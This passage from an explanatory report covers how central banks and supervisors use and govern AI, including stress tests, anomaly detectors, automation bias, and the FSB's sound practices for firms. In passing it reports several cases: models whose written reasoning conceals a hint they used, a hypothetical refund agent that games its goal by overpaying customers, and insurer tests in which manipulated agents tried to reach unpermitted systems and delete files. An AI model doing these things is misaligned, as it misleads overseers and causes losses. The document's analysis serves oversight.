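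Japan also arranged access to defensive tools. Japan's FSA (2026) reported that OpenAI's tool was available to the three largest banks by late June, and that a Google tool for finding flaws and writing patches would follow. These preparations don't show how the banks would perform in an attack. The smaller institutions that received the same nine instructions have far fewer people to carry them out.

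### What an exercise can test

A better test is to make banks practise responding to an attack, as the ECB did in 2024 with a cyber stress test of 109 banks. In the scenario, every preventive measure had failed and attackers had damaged the databases of each bank's core systems. The banks explained how they would respond, and 28 also had to carry out an actual recovery test, followed by an ECB visit. The ECB concluded that banks had response and recovery plans but needed to improve them. It said banks should be able to meet their own targets for restoring services and should better assess their reliance on outside suppliers.

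The ECB's exercise tested recovery well, because a bank needs more than a good plan to restore a database. But the scenario predated Mythos, and the ECB assessed each bank's recovery without simulating how one bank's hoarding would affect another. The IMF note recommends that authorities combine the operational side of such exercises with financial stresses, including cash shortages, margin calls and forced sales.

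A crisis exercise involving AI could start with an attack on software that eight banks share, on a day when bond prices are already falling. Within an hour, three banks can't send payments, and a fake video claims that one of them is insolvent. The other five must decide whether to patch immediately, shut down or carry on. The central bank must decide whether to lend to a bank whose records it can't check, and who should tell the public what is true. The organisers could run the exercise twice, giving participants a day to make these decisions the first time and an hour the second, to find out which ones they can't make in time.

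No regulator in these examples has yet run such an exercise. Besides its 2027 stress test, the Bank of England is considering AI scenarios for programmes such as CBEST, in which specialists attack a firm's live systems under strict controls to see whether its staff notice. UK Finance, the British banking industry's trade body, says the emphasis is on attacks that hit several firms at once and leave little time to respond.

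## What do central banks and supervisors use AI for?

About three-quarters of the supervisors in Central Banking's *Supervision Benchmarks 2026* (2026) had adopted AI in some form. Their most common uses were summarising and preparing documents, and fewer than half (45.7%) used it to analyse data.

Adrian gives more ambitious examples in the July post. He writes that authorities in France, Portugal, Germany and Japan apply machine learning to securities and derivatives data to find anomalies, and that the Federal Reserve, the ECB and the Bank of Canada use natural-language processing (software that analyses ordinary text) on supervisory reports and consumer complaints. He doesn't name any tools. The table sets his examples beside tools that appear in the BIS's *The use of artificial intelligence for policy purposes* (2025), an article for S&P Global by Fernández, Charnay and colleagues, and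 a newsletter from the German legal publisher R&W (2025).

| Authority | Adrian's example | A known tool or test | Who uses the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Trading data | ALMA flags suspicious trading | Market-abuse investigators |
| France | Trading data | Veridic ranks life insurance products by complexity | Insurance supervisors |
| Portugal | Trading data | A virtual assistant answers questions about retail banking | The public |
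| Federal Reserve | Text | LEX finds relevant passages in millions of files | Bank supervisors |
| ECB | Text | Athena sorts documents, gauges their tone and flags new themes | Bank supervisors |
| Canada | Text | An experiment looked for unusual payments in the large-value payment system | Researchers |

Only the German, American and ECB tools do the kind of work Adrian describes. Japan's closest match is probably the AI that the Tokyo Stock Exchange began using in 2018 to help staff screen trades for manipulation. The other authorities may well have undisclosed tools that fit his examples better, since they have good reason not to tell traders how they look for abuse.

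### Finding odd trades and wrong data

BaFin, Germany's financial supervisor, uses a system called ALMA to look for suspicious trading on exchanges and other markets. In May 2024, BaFin added a machine-learning algorithm that it had trained on more than 1,500 trading patterns its staff had investigated over the previous five years. Staff decide which cases to pursue and concentrate on the most serious. In 2024, they found signs of market manipulation in 18 of their analyses.

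In June 2025 BaFin's president, Mark Branson, said ALMA's results had become more accurate and the chances of catching abusive traders had never been higher, as Sims (2025) reported in *German financial watchdog*. Branson gave no figures. To judge the claim, an outsider would need to know how many innocent trades ALMA flags and how many cases of manipulation it misses.

A system that learns from past cases is best at finding similar ones. Central banks also use a method called an isolation forest, which needs no examples of wrongdoing. It repeatedly splits the data at random points and counts how many splits it takes to separate each record from the rest.

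Suppose a central bank has reports of 1,000 derivatives contracts. All but one are worth between $5 million and $50 million, and a clerk has entered the last as $20 billion. A random cut between the smallest and largest values will separate the $20 billion contract from the rest more than 99% of the time. An ordinary contract typically takes about 13 cuts. The algorithm repeats the process many times and converts the average number of cuts, *h*, into a score:

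score = 2^(−h/c)

Here *c*, the average number of cuts for a dataset of that size, is about 13. The odd contract scores about 0.95 and an ordinary one about 0.5, so staff would check the odd one first.

The ECB uses this method to look for outliers in the data behind the euro short-term rate, a benchmark for overnight borrowing costs. Most of that data consists of categories, which the ECB first converts into numbers. In a related example from the BIS report, experts review the records a model flags, and their corrections improve the model.

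Finding errors like these matters because a supervisor can't map correlation risk with wrong data. But the method would be a poor way to detect herding. It flags records that differ from the rest, and when many traders rush to sell, their trades look alike.

### Why alerts need people

Even a good detector produces mostly false alerts when abuse is rare. Suppose 100 of a million trades are abusive, and a detector catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 1% of honest trades. It will flag 90 abusive trades and 9,999 honest ones, so fewer than one alert in 100 is correct. If the supervisor acted on every alert automatically, it would make about 10,000 false accusations. If staff spent ten minutes on each alert, they would need about 1,700 hours, or roughly one person's working year.

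| Detector | Abusive trades flagged | Honest trades flagged | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Catches 100%, wrongly flags 1% | 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| Catches 60%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 60 | 100 | 37.5% |

Catching every abusive trade hardly improves the alerts. Flagging fewer honest trades improves them much more, but supervisors usually do this by making the detector less sensitive, as in the last row, so it misses more abuse.

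Most banks look for money laundering with fixed rules, such as flagging every cash deposit above a certain size, and the BIS says it is not uncommon for 95% or more of the alerts to be false. Its Project Aurora tested an alternative on invented payment data. Criminals often move money through several banks, and each bank sees only the payments it sends or receives. Aurora combined encrypted data from many banks and used a type of AI that analyses the links between accounts. It found up to three times as many complex schemes as the rules did, with up to 80% fewer false alerts.

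If a bank had 9,500 false alerts, an 80% cut would leave 1,900. But some of the reduction came from pooling the data, which privacy laws may prevent. The launderers in the test also behaved as its designers expected, whereas real ones would change their methods once they knew about the system.

### Searching reports and complaints

Bank supervisors receive far more text than they can read, including board minutes, internal bank documents and inspection reports. A keyword search helps only if they guess the words a document uses. A search for "cloud contract" will miss a note that "directors have yet to discuss outsourced computing".

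Language models avoid this problem by turning each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Software then measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. If each passage had only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) would have a similarity of 0. The calculation is the same for real embeddings, which contain hundreds or thousands of numbers.

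ECB staff use Athena to see which concerns are becoming more common across banks. It relies on models adapted to supervisory documents. The Federal Reserve's LEX helps supervisors find material they need for a review. The BIS reports that LEX shortens review times, but doesn't say by how much or whether it helps supervisors find more problems.

The same methods could help with complaints. If complaints about frozen accounts at one bank rose from 20 to 300 in a week, software could group them even if every customer described the problem differently. Staff would still have to find out whether the cause was a technical fault, fraud or a shortage of cash.

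General models can misunderstand specialist language. BIS researchers retrained some on thousands of central bankers' speeches and research papers, which raised their accuracy with monetary terms from about 50–60% to 90%. These were small models of an older type, so the gain would probably be smaller with today's best models.

### Forecasting and monitoring

Official GDP figures appear weeks after a quarter ends, so central banks estimate the current state of the economy from the data already available, a practice called nowcasting. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York's system condenses many data series into a few underlying factors and uses them to estimate GDP. AI lets economists add sources that don't start out as numbers, such as news articles and satellite images.

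In one system, a model picks out social media messages about prices and sorts them into those that suggest higher inflation, lower inflation or neither. If 50% of a day's messages suggest higher inflation and 30% suggest lower, the balance is the difference, +20 percentage points. The measure is available daily, unlike most surveys, but people who post about prices may not be typical of the population.

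In Central Banking's *Economics Benchmarks 2026 report* (2026), central bank economists rated AI's impact on their work at three out of five on average, almost 50% higher than in 2023 and 2024.

Forecasting a financial crisis is much harder than estimating GDP, because there are few crises to learn from. A country with two banking crises in 50 years gives a model two examples, which may have had different causes. The BIS therefore sees limited value in using AI alone to forecast crises, and recommends combining AI forecasts with expert judgement.

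AI is more useful for monitoring individual loans, because central banks have data on millions of them. Brazil's central bank uses a tool called ADAM to find borrowers on whom a lender has underestimated its likely losses. Supervisors can then make the lender set aside more money for those losses.

### Office work

Much of the AI that supervisors use is similar to what any large office uses. BaFin built its own assistant, RAGulator, and runs it entirely in its own data centres so that confidential information doesn't reach outside suppliers. An employee said in a BaFin interview that the assistant can take over time-consuming routine tasks.

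Many such assistants use retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches approved documents for passages relevant to a question, then gives the question and the passages to a language model. The Bank of Portugal's public assistant works this way with the country's banking rules. Retrieval makes it easier to check an answer against its source, but the model can still misread the passage.

The time savings can be large. Italy's securities regulator, CONSOB, now takes ten minutes instead of four hours to check a green bond's documents for misleading environmental claims, according to Fernández and colleagues. One central bank they interviewed uses an AI agent to identify a firm's main risks and suggest what analysts should do next. Reviews that took a week now take less than a day. The central bank also said the agent raised issues that people might have missed, though the article doesn't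 report how many were real.

### How far adoption has gone

Surveys give very different impressions of how much AI supervisors use, mainly because they ask about different things.

| Survey | Who responded | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Supervision Benchmarks*, 2026 | 35 supervisory institutions | 74% used some AI |
| *Risk Management Benchmarks*, 2026 | Risk departments of 48 central banks | 60% used some AI |
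| *State of SupTech Report*, December 2025 | 148 supervisors | 34% had at least a pilot of generative AI; 2% had sustained deployment |

The 74% figure was up from 24.2% a year earlier, according to Central Banking's *Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption* (2026). With so few respondents, a change in who answered could explain part of the jump. A supervisor counts as a user even if only a few of its employees summarise documents with a chatbot. The 60% figure comes from Central Banking's *Benchmarks data reveals AI use gap in risk management* (2026), where the most common uses were again research, drafting and transcription.

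The *State of SupTech Report*, which Fernández and colleagues draw on, is a better guide to the tools supervisors depend on. Only 2% of the 148 authorities, or about three, had sustained deployment, while 30% of financial firms in another survey said they had fully deployed generative AI. Both figures exclude older machine learning, which many central banks have used for years.

On 28 October 2026, the BIS's Irving Fisher Committee, which works on central bank statistics, published Cova's *AI readiness in central banks* (2026), which describes significant interest in AI for a wide range of activities. *IFC survey on central banks' use of AI and ML* (Naudon, 2025) reports on the committee's previous survey, which covered 60 jurisdictions in autumn 2024. A third of central banks were discussing AI extensively for their own use, and only 5% were not discussing it at all. The central banks named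 a shortage of skills and the difficulty of dealing with the risks as the main barriers.

In a May 2024 survey of 52 central banks, nearly nine in ten said recruitment had become harder over the previous five years. Private firms pay more, and some central banks can hire only citizens or people who pass a civil service exam. Supervisors also have trouble connecting AI to old computer systems and keeping confidential data secure.

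The skills shortage affects more than their own tools. In the *State of SupTech Report*, 54% of supervisors said they lacked the ability to assess AI models, a skill they would need for much of what Adrian asks.

Poorer countries probably lag behind, but the evidence is weaker than usually suggested. Central Banking's *Risk Management Benchmarks 2026* (2026) found more extensive adoption in advanced economies and the larger emerging ones. Fernández and colleagues report that only 1.8% of supervisors in developing economies have AI in widespread production. Sustained use of generative AI is also rare among supervisors overall, at only 2%. The gap may be clearer in authorities' ability to build and maintain AI systems, since shortages of AI and data skills are worse in developing economies.

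### Does SupTech make supervision better?

Most of the published benefits are time savings, which improve supervision only if staff use the time well, for example to inspect more banks. The BIS says central banks report "considerable success" with machine learning, including more accurate forecasts and better detection of compliance problems, but these are the central banks' own assessments.

The strongest evidence that SupTech changes what banks do comes from Brazil. Since late 2010, its central bank has used an early-warning system that compares each lender's figures with its past figures and those of similar lenders, and looks for inconsistencies. It might flag a bank whose capital has fallen quickly but is still above the legal minimum. Analysts investigate the alert and pass it to supervisors, who may email the bank or visit it.

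Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik (2025), in *The disciplining effect of bank supervision*, studied 1,285 lenders, 204 of which received this kind of attention at least once between 2010 and 2022. They compared changes at those lenders with changes at the others. Suppose problem loans rise from 5% to 6.2% of all loans at the lenders that received attention, and from 5% to 5.2% at the rest. The estimated effect would be the difference between the two increases, which is one percentage point, or 20% of the original level.

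The actual increase was also about 20%, both in the problem loans lenders reported after supervisors intervened and in the money they set aside for losses. These loans had most likely been bad already, because the lenders also lowered their riskiest borrowers' credit ratings to levels closer to those other lenders gave the same firms. Other banks in the same municipality also changed their reporting, perhaps because they expected supervisors to look at them next.

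Affected lenders also cut credit by 5% to firms behind on their payments, relative to stronger firms, and charged the weaker firms more. Employment and revenue at those firms fell by about 1%. Total lending and the lenders' capital did not change significantly, so the alerts appear to have made lenders more careful without causing a general credit squeeze.

The supervisors did not choose lenders at random, and affected lenders tended to be larger and to have less spare capital. Degryse and colleagues found similar results when they compared each affected lender with a similar unaffected one, and the two groups had followed similar trends before the alerts. Both findings make it less likely that differences between the lenders explain the results.

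The software's effect is hard to separate from the supervisors', because the study measures what happens when an alert leads a supervisor to contact a bank. A supervisor who had found the same problem by hand might have had the same effect. The effects were stronger when more experienced supervisors handled the case, which suggests that a central bank couldn't get the same results by buying the software and cutting staff.

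In *Technological innovation in bank supervision*, the three economists call their work the first empirical analysis of how SupTech influences banks' behaviour. The system they studied predates modern language models, so their results can't show whether a supervisor with an AI assistant finds more problems. A central bank could test that by giving an AI assistant to a randomly chosen half of its supervisory teams and comparing what the two halves find. It would also have to track which problems came to light later, because a team that reports few problems may have missed some.

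## How should central banks govern the AI they use?

In the July post, Adrian endorses the principle that AI should support supervisors' judgement, not replace it. Most authorities can easily follow this for now because their staff are free to ignore the tools. Prenio (2025), in *Starting with the basics*, surveyed 42 authorities and found that 12 used generative AI in supervision. Only one had a tool that staff needed to complete a supervisory process.

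The principle becomes harder to follow as the number of outputs grows. Suppose AI screens 5,000 documents and transactions a day, and ten employees each spend seven hours reviewing the results. They have about 50 seconds per item, so in practice the AI is making most of the decisions even though a person approves every result.

### When people trust a tool too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's advice without enough checking. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit. Students without an automated aid responded correctly to 97% of a set of events, compared with 59% for students whose aid failed to flag those events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though other instruments showed it was wrong.

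Experts make the same mistake. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms and showed them ratings that supposedly came from an AI system.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| High | 82% | 46% |

An experiment with management consultants comes closer to a supervisor's work. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues chose a business problem on which GPT-4 was likely to give a misleading answer. To solve it, the consultants had to combine spreadsheet figures with interview notes. About 84% of those without AI got the right answer, compared with 60–70% of those who used it.

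None of these experiments involved bank supervisors, who usually have more time and can consult colleagues, but the results suggest that a human reviewer can be a weak safeguard. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found across 106 experiments that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. A central bank therefore has to measure whether its staff improve a tool's results.

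### Who checks, and who can overrule?

The BIS's *Governance of AI adoption in central banks* (2025) recommends treating the output of generative AI as a draft for an expert to review, and ensuring that people can override AI systems. If a system produces 5,000 outputs a day, experts can't review them all properly, so the central bank has to decide which ones matter most.

One sensible rule is for a named person to decide anything that could lead to action against a bank, and for staff to check a random sample of the AI's other outputs. If there are 5,000 of these a day and 2% are wrong, a daily sample of 100 will contain about two errors. The other 98 or so will go unnoticed, but within a few weeks managers will have a good estimate of the error rate. The sample has to include items the AI passed as harmless, or staff won't find out what it misses.

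The reviewer needs the original documents, the data the tool used, and the tool's record on similar cases. For the most serious decisions, supervisors can write down their own view before they see the AI's output, so that it is less likely to sway them.

How freely staff can overrule an AI tool should depend on which mistake is worse. For example, a supervisor might be free to inspect a bank that the tool rates as safe, but need a colleague's signature to skip one that it rates as risky. Managers should also record how often staff overrule the tool and whether the staff or the tool turned out to be right. Overruling 1% of ratings is fine if the tool is right 99% of the time, but worrying if it is right 90% of the time.

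A central bank could test its staff more directly by planting errors for them to catch. Airports test security staff this way by adding images of fake weapons to X-ray screens. If a central bank planted 50 wrong ratings and staff caught 20, managers could expect about 60% of real errors of the same kind to get through.

AI can also check other AI. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that some securities regulators are experimenting with this. It helps with the volume of checking, but a second model may make the same mistakes as the first.

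Danielsson and Uthemann raise the more basic objection that people can't effectively oversee AI that works at machine speed, and that waiting for human approval could make a crisis worse. Jakubowski (2026) reports in *BoE told 'human-in-the-loop' model is breaking down as AI scales* that financial firms have raised similar doubts about their own controls.

The objection applies to emergency lending much more than to supervision, where a decision to inspect a bank can usually wait a day. Even the automatic loans that Danielsson and Uthemann propose involve human judgement, because people set the conditions beforehand. But setting the right conditions depends on foreseeing the kind of crisis that occurs.

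### One tool from proposal to retirement

Risk managers from seven central banks in the Americas prepared the BIS guidance. They recommend ten actions, including setting up an AI committee with members from different departments, keeping an inventory of tools, and reporting incidents. They also adapt the common "three lines of defence" system. The staff who use a tool manage its risks, risk and compliance staff set the rules and challenge those users, and auditors check both groups.

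The guidance is general. To apply it to a case, suppose a supervisor oversees 200 banks, can inspect 20 in depth each year, and wants a model to rank them.

| Stage | Who is responsible | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Inspection team and AI committee | Purpose, banned uses, named owner |
| Data checks | Data and security staff | Sources, dates, level of confidentiality, known gaps |
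| Validation | Specialists who didn't build the model | Test results, including cases it got wrong |
| Approval | AI committee | Conditions, objections, expiry date |
| Monitoring | Inspection team and risk staff | Rankings, overrides with reasons, incidents, changes of version |
| Retirement | Owner, with a check by auditors | Final version and data, reason for withdrawal |

At the proposal stage, the team may fail to define risk. A model that predicts failure would rank a small bank with $1 billion of deposits and a 5% chance of failing as riskier than a large bank with $100 billion and a 1% chance. A model that predicts damage would reverse the order, because the expected deposits caught up in a failure are $1 billion at the large bank and $50 million at the small one.

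Data problems can make a model look better than it is. Suppose a bank failed in March and corrected its earlier accounts in June. A model trained on the corrected accounts would appear to predict the failure, although nobody had those figures at the time. Assembling the data can also be difficult. BIS's *High expectation but low integration* (2026) found that almost half of the supervisory authorities surveyed still had fragmented information systems, so one bank's records may be spread over several databases.

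In validation, specialists test the model on data from years left out of its training and compare it with the existing method. Suppose 12 banks had serious problems in the test year, and the model put eight of them in its top 20 while the inspectors' list included six. A difference of two banks could easily be luck, so the specialists should test several years and examine the four banks the model missed.

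A tool that the committee approves for one narrow purpose could later be used for others. For example, a ranking meant for planning inspections might influence decisions on licences or capital requirements, which nobody has tested it for. Giving each approval an expiry date forces the committee to review the tool again.

Once a model is in use, conditions can change from those in its training data, which is known as data drift. For example, a model trained on years of low interest rates has little data on how banks can lose money on bonds when rates rise from 1% to 5%. Banks may also learn what the model measures and improve those figures without becoming safer.

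Inspections also affect the data used to train the model. If the supervisor inspects only the banks at the top of the ranking, it will find problems mainly there, and the next version will be trained to treat those banks as the ones with problems. Random inspections help, but slowly, because with four problem banks among the other 180, four extra random inspections a year would have only a 9% chance of finding any of them that year. The supervisor therefore also needs to use complaints, whistleblower reports and later failures to find out what the model missed.

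Retiring a model can also cause problems, though it is not among the ten actions in the guidance. Another team may keep using the model's old scores in a spreadsheet after it is retired. A bank may also challenge a decision in court three years later, when nobody can reproduce the ranking that led to the inspection.

### What explanations show and what they miss

The BIS advises central banks to use only AI results that they can explain. A common way to explain a ranking model's results is to use Shapley values, an idea from game theory, to divide each score among the facts that produced it. If the average bank scores 20 and Bank X scores 50 because it has little capital and its lending is growing fast, this method estimates how much each of those two facts contributed to the 30-point difference.

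| Facts about Bank X in the model | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 20 |
| Low capital only | 30 |
| Fast loan growth only | 24 |
| Both | 50 |

Low capital adds 10 points if it comes first and 26 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 18. Fast growth adds 4 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 12. The two values add up to the 30 points that separate Bank X from the average bank.

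If Bank X had normal capital, its score would fall by 26, from 50 to 24. A supervisor might wrongly conclude that it would fall by only 18, because much of the score comes from the combination of the two facts, and the method divides that part equally between them.

Another method is to find the smallest change that would alter the result. For example, Bank X might drop off the inspection list if its capital ratio rose from 9% to 10.5%. This is easy to understand, but other changes might have the same effect, and a bank that knew the threshold could aim just above it.

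Both methods describe the model but give little evidence of whether it is right. If Bank X had hidden its bad loans, for example, the explanation of its score would look just as convincing.

With generative AI, supervisors usually rely on citations or on the model's written reasoning. Several authorities in Prenio's survey are building chatbots that cite the regulation behind each answer so that staff can check it. Written reasoning is less reliable. In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave models test questions with hints to the answers. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Newer models may do better, but plausible written reasoning still doesn't prove that the model followed those steps.

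Taken literally, the BIS advice would rule out most uses of generative AI. A more practical standard is that staff must be able to justify any decision with evidence about the supervised bank, without mentioning the AI. A high score from an AI tool is enough reason to start a review, but any penalty that follows should be justified by that evidence alone.

### Confidential data, generative AI and agents

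Outsiders can compare the AI rules of only a few central banks, because most have not published any. In a 2024 survey reported in *Governance and implementation of artificial intelligence in central banks* (Araujo, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025), only 5% of respondents had published an AI policy. Another 30% had an internal policy, and the rest were still writing one or had none.

The Federal Reserve Board is among the more open central banks about its use of AI. Its *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-24-10* describes a policy that sets permitted uses, risk-management requirements and adoption goals for both the Board's own work and the tasks it delegates to the regional Reserve Banks. The Board also publishes a list of its AI uses at least once a year, as US law requires. Entries in the *AI Use Case Inventory 2025* show, for example, whether a tool is in use and whether it involves personal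 information. Since October 2026 the Federal Reserve has called the programme "super intelligence" instead of AI.

Authorities differ most in how they protect confidential data. BaFin keeps its assistant in-house, and the Bank of Korea has its own platform. Araujo and colleagues found that 35% of central banks used cloud services in regular business, 39% only tested them and 26% did not allow them.

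Three-quarters of the central banks in that survey restricted AI tools. Yet Prenio found that supervisors widely used public tools such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek for basic document work, a category that includes drafting and editing inspection reports. Such reports can contain information that would start a bank run if it leaked. But if a central bank bans AI tools completely, staff may secretly use them through their own accounts. The BIS suggests monitoring network traffic for this, but giving staff a safe tool that works well would probably prevent more of it.

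Authorities' views differ most on agents. The Star's *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026) reports that the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance concluded that, to match the systems they supervise, regulators need agents that can act without human oversight. This is hard to reconcile with Adrian's principle. OMFIF's *Central banks are confronting the AI dilemma* (2025) describes a group of central banks that keep AI away from decisions with financial, reputational or political consequences. NDTV's *World's Central Banks Are Wary Of AI, Struggling To Quit The Dollar* quotes one participant as saying that "decisions must remain with people". The group discussed how central banks invest their reserves, so its members may allow AI a larger role in supervision.

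Both positions allow for agents with limited permissions. An agent could collect a bank's filings, compare them with last year's and draft questions, and a supervisor would decide whether to send the questions. The central bank would need to give the agent its own login so auditors could tell its actions from those of staff.

### Whose model to use

A central bank can buy access to a frontier model, run an open model on its own computers, or use a national platform. An open model is one that anyone can download.

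| Option | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model from outside | Highest capability | The supplier may receive confidential data, and can change or withdraw the model |
| Open model run in-house | Data stays inside, and the version can stay fixed | Needs hardware and specialists |
| National platform | Domestic control, and a better fit with local language and law | May be less capable, and depends on one domestic supplier |

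In the 2024 survey, 63% of central banks used both open and closed models, 14% used only closed ones and 14% used only open ones.

In 2025, Danielsson and Uthemann thought central banks would probably have to outsource their AI because commercial models performed better. They suggested using suppliers based in the same country to ease concerns about security and control. The case for outsourcing is weaker now that open models are, by Danielsson's own estimate, only months behind the best. A model from a few months ago is often good enough for searching regulations or summarising board minutes.

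Staff can also keep an in-house model as it is until they are ready to change it, so they avoid repeated tests and can reproduce old results. But they become responsible for finding and fixing its security flaws.

### Can a supervisor see what the banks' models miss?

Danielsson warns that a supervisor who uses the same models as the banks will miss the same dangers. The supervisor's job is to find risks that no single bank can see. If the banks' models and the supervisor's model all fail to detect a risk, their agreement will look like evidence that all is well. This overlap is likely, since The Star reported that 76% of the financial firms in the Cambridge survey relied on OpenAI.

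Danielsson also thinks trust in AI will grow in ordinary years, although models are weakest on rare crises, when supervisors need them most. He names the Bank of Korea, which runs a domestic model, as the exception among authorities. He thinks switching to an open model doesn't solve the problem, because developers train open models on much the same data.

The earlier experiments on model errors give a rough idea of how much a different model would help. If the bank's model and the supervisor's each miss a danger with probability *p*, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both miss it is:

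p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two models each miss 10% of dangers and their errors are independent, both will miss 1% of dangers. With the average correlations that Begin and colleagues found, both would miss 7.1% if they were the same model (ρ = 0.68) and 4.6% if they were different models (ρ = 0.40). These figures are rough because the correlations come from quiz questions, but using a different model probably removes only part of the overlap.

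Different information may help more. Supervisors have access to every bank's confidential reports, and no bank's model does. Inspectors can also visit a bank, examine individual loans and talk to staff. Supervisors can also apply simple rules, such as looking at any bank whose lending grows by more than 30% in a year, which are crude but not subject to a language model's errors.

Using the same model as the banks also has an advantage, because it can help a supervisor predict how the banks' systems will react to news. A central bank could use the banks' model for that purpose, and use inspectors, simple rules and a different model to look for what the banks' model misses.

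Danielsson's objection concerns where supervision is heading, and nobody has shown that a shared model has caused a supervisor to miss a risk. Few authorities depend on generative AI, so there is still time to keep the other methods in use.

### Scarce expertise

The shortage of skilled staff makes all of this harder. Harish Natarajan of the World Bank, quoted in The Star, says authorities in emerging markets often lack the data as well as the skills.

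IMF staff worry about a lasting divide between advanced and developing economies. Bains, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *AI Projects in Financial Supervisory Authorities*, report that 75% of authorities in advanced economies had adopted SupTech tools in 2024, compared with 58% in emerging and developing ones. That gap of 17 percentage points was down from 25 a year earlier, but the number of respondents rose from 64 to 164, so the narrowing may not be real. In Prenio's smaller survey, about as many authorities in emerging markets as in advanced economies were working on generative AI.

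Araujo and colleagues found that about half of central banks in emerging markets expected to spend at least 5% of their budgets on AI within three years, compared with less than a quarter in advanced economies. But only 28% of the emerging-market banks had a central function to coordinate AI, compared with 52% in advanced economies, and about half appeared to have no guidelines for its use. Some may therefore buy AI tools before they have anyone who can check them.

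Adrian suggests that authorities consider using specialised external institutions to assess complex AI systems, but doesn't name any. Universities, consultancies and public bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute are possible choices. They could test, for example, whether a ranking changes when someone rewords a report without altering its meaning. They would know less about whether a highly ranked bank deserves an inspection.

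Outside help also brings conflicts of interest, since a consultancy may be selling AI to the banks the supervisor oversees. Confidentiality is easier to manage if outside specialists work on the supervisor's computers or use invented data. The supervisor still needs at least one or two employees who can decide what to test and recognise a poor answer, and it remains responsible for the decisions.

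Sharing specialists would make this cheaper, and the BIS recommends that central banks cooperate to gain economies of scale. Suppose validating a tool takes one specialist six months, and ten small supervisors each introduce one tool a year. If each hires its own specialist, they need ten people, who each spend half their time on validation. A shared team of five could do the same work, but all ten supervisors would then depend on that team's judgement, so a flaw in its methods could affect all ten countries.

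## How strict should the rules for financial firms' AI be?

Supervisors who struggle to check their own AI tools must also decide how much to demand of the firms they oversee. Adrian asks for stronger oversight in the July post but doesn't propose a rulebook. Regulators, industry bodies and critics largely agree on what a well-run firm should do with AI, but disagree about whether authorities should require it, and for which uses.

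### The FSB's 12 sound practices

The FSB's sound practices are the nearest thing to an agreed list. The FSB published a draft for comment on 10 June 2026 and the final version on 15 October. As DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) explains, the first four practices cover the whole organisation and the other eight cover how AI systems are managed throughout their life.

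| Practice | What a firm would do |
|---|---|
| 1. Strategic direction | Have senior leaders decide what AI is for and how much risk to accept |
| 2. Accountability | Set out who is responsible for what |
| 3. Risk management | Add AI to existing risk controls and keep records of its uses |
| 4. Adaptability | Update skills and controls as the technology changes |
| 5. Risk assessment | Judge how important and risky each use is, before launch and afterwards |
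| 6. Technology selection | Choose a model that suits the task and its risks |
| 7. Data governance | Keep data accurate, complete and secure |
| 8. Explainability | Favour models that people can explain, or add other controls |
| 9. Performance | Test each system and keep monitoring it |
| 10. Human oversight | Match supervision to the system's risk and autonomy |
| 11. Cyber security | Prepare for threats specific to AI |
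| 12. Outside suppliers | Manage dependence on AI providers and plan for their failure |

The FSB calls these practices a "menu" and says they are not an international standard. A small firm, or a large one with a low-risk use, may apply only the relevant practices or modify them. The practices don't replace local law.

According to Orrick (2026), the FSB also said in June that it had not designed the practices for risks from frontier models, though some would help. Practice 11 could help a bank withstand an attack by someone using a model like Mythos. But the practices are for financial firms, so they don't cover how AI developers should test such models or when they should release them.

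Although the FSB's 12 practices are voluntary, the law firm Skadden expects them to influence supervisors because they bring together what major regulators already ask for (*The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, 2026). Ignoring the practices becomes awkward for banks once a supervisor starts asking which ones they follow.

### What changed between June and October

The main changes concern AI agents. The June draft favoured "human-in-command" oversight, in which people set an agent's limits but don't approve each decision, because individual approvals become unworkable as decisions multiply. The final version asks for more intensive oversight of higher-risk uses. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval.

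Good triggers are hard to set because a limit on individual payments can miss many small losses. Suppose a bank's agent pays 10,000 refunds a day and needs approval for any above $500. If 1% are that large, staff review 100 a day, which is manageable. But if the agent has learned that generous refunds end complaints quickly, it could overpay the other 9,900 customers by $30 each. The bank would lose $297,000 in a day without any of those refunds needing approval. It needs a second trigger, such as a limit on the daily total.

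The FSB also dropped its suggestion that firms treat AI agents as "synthetic employees". The final version warns instead that agents don't reason like humans and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. For example, an agent told to clear a backlog of complaints might close them all unread, which an employee would know not to do.

Other revisions cover documentation, transparency and outside suppliers. The final report also describes tests at a large life insurer in which people could manipulate AI agents into trying to enter systems the agents had no permission to use. One agent tried to delete data files. The insurer found these problems during testing, which is a good argument for practice 9.

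### The case for a lighter touch

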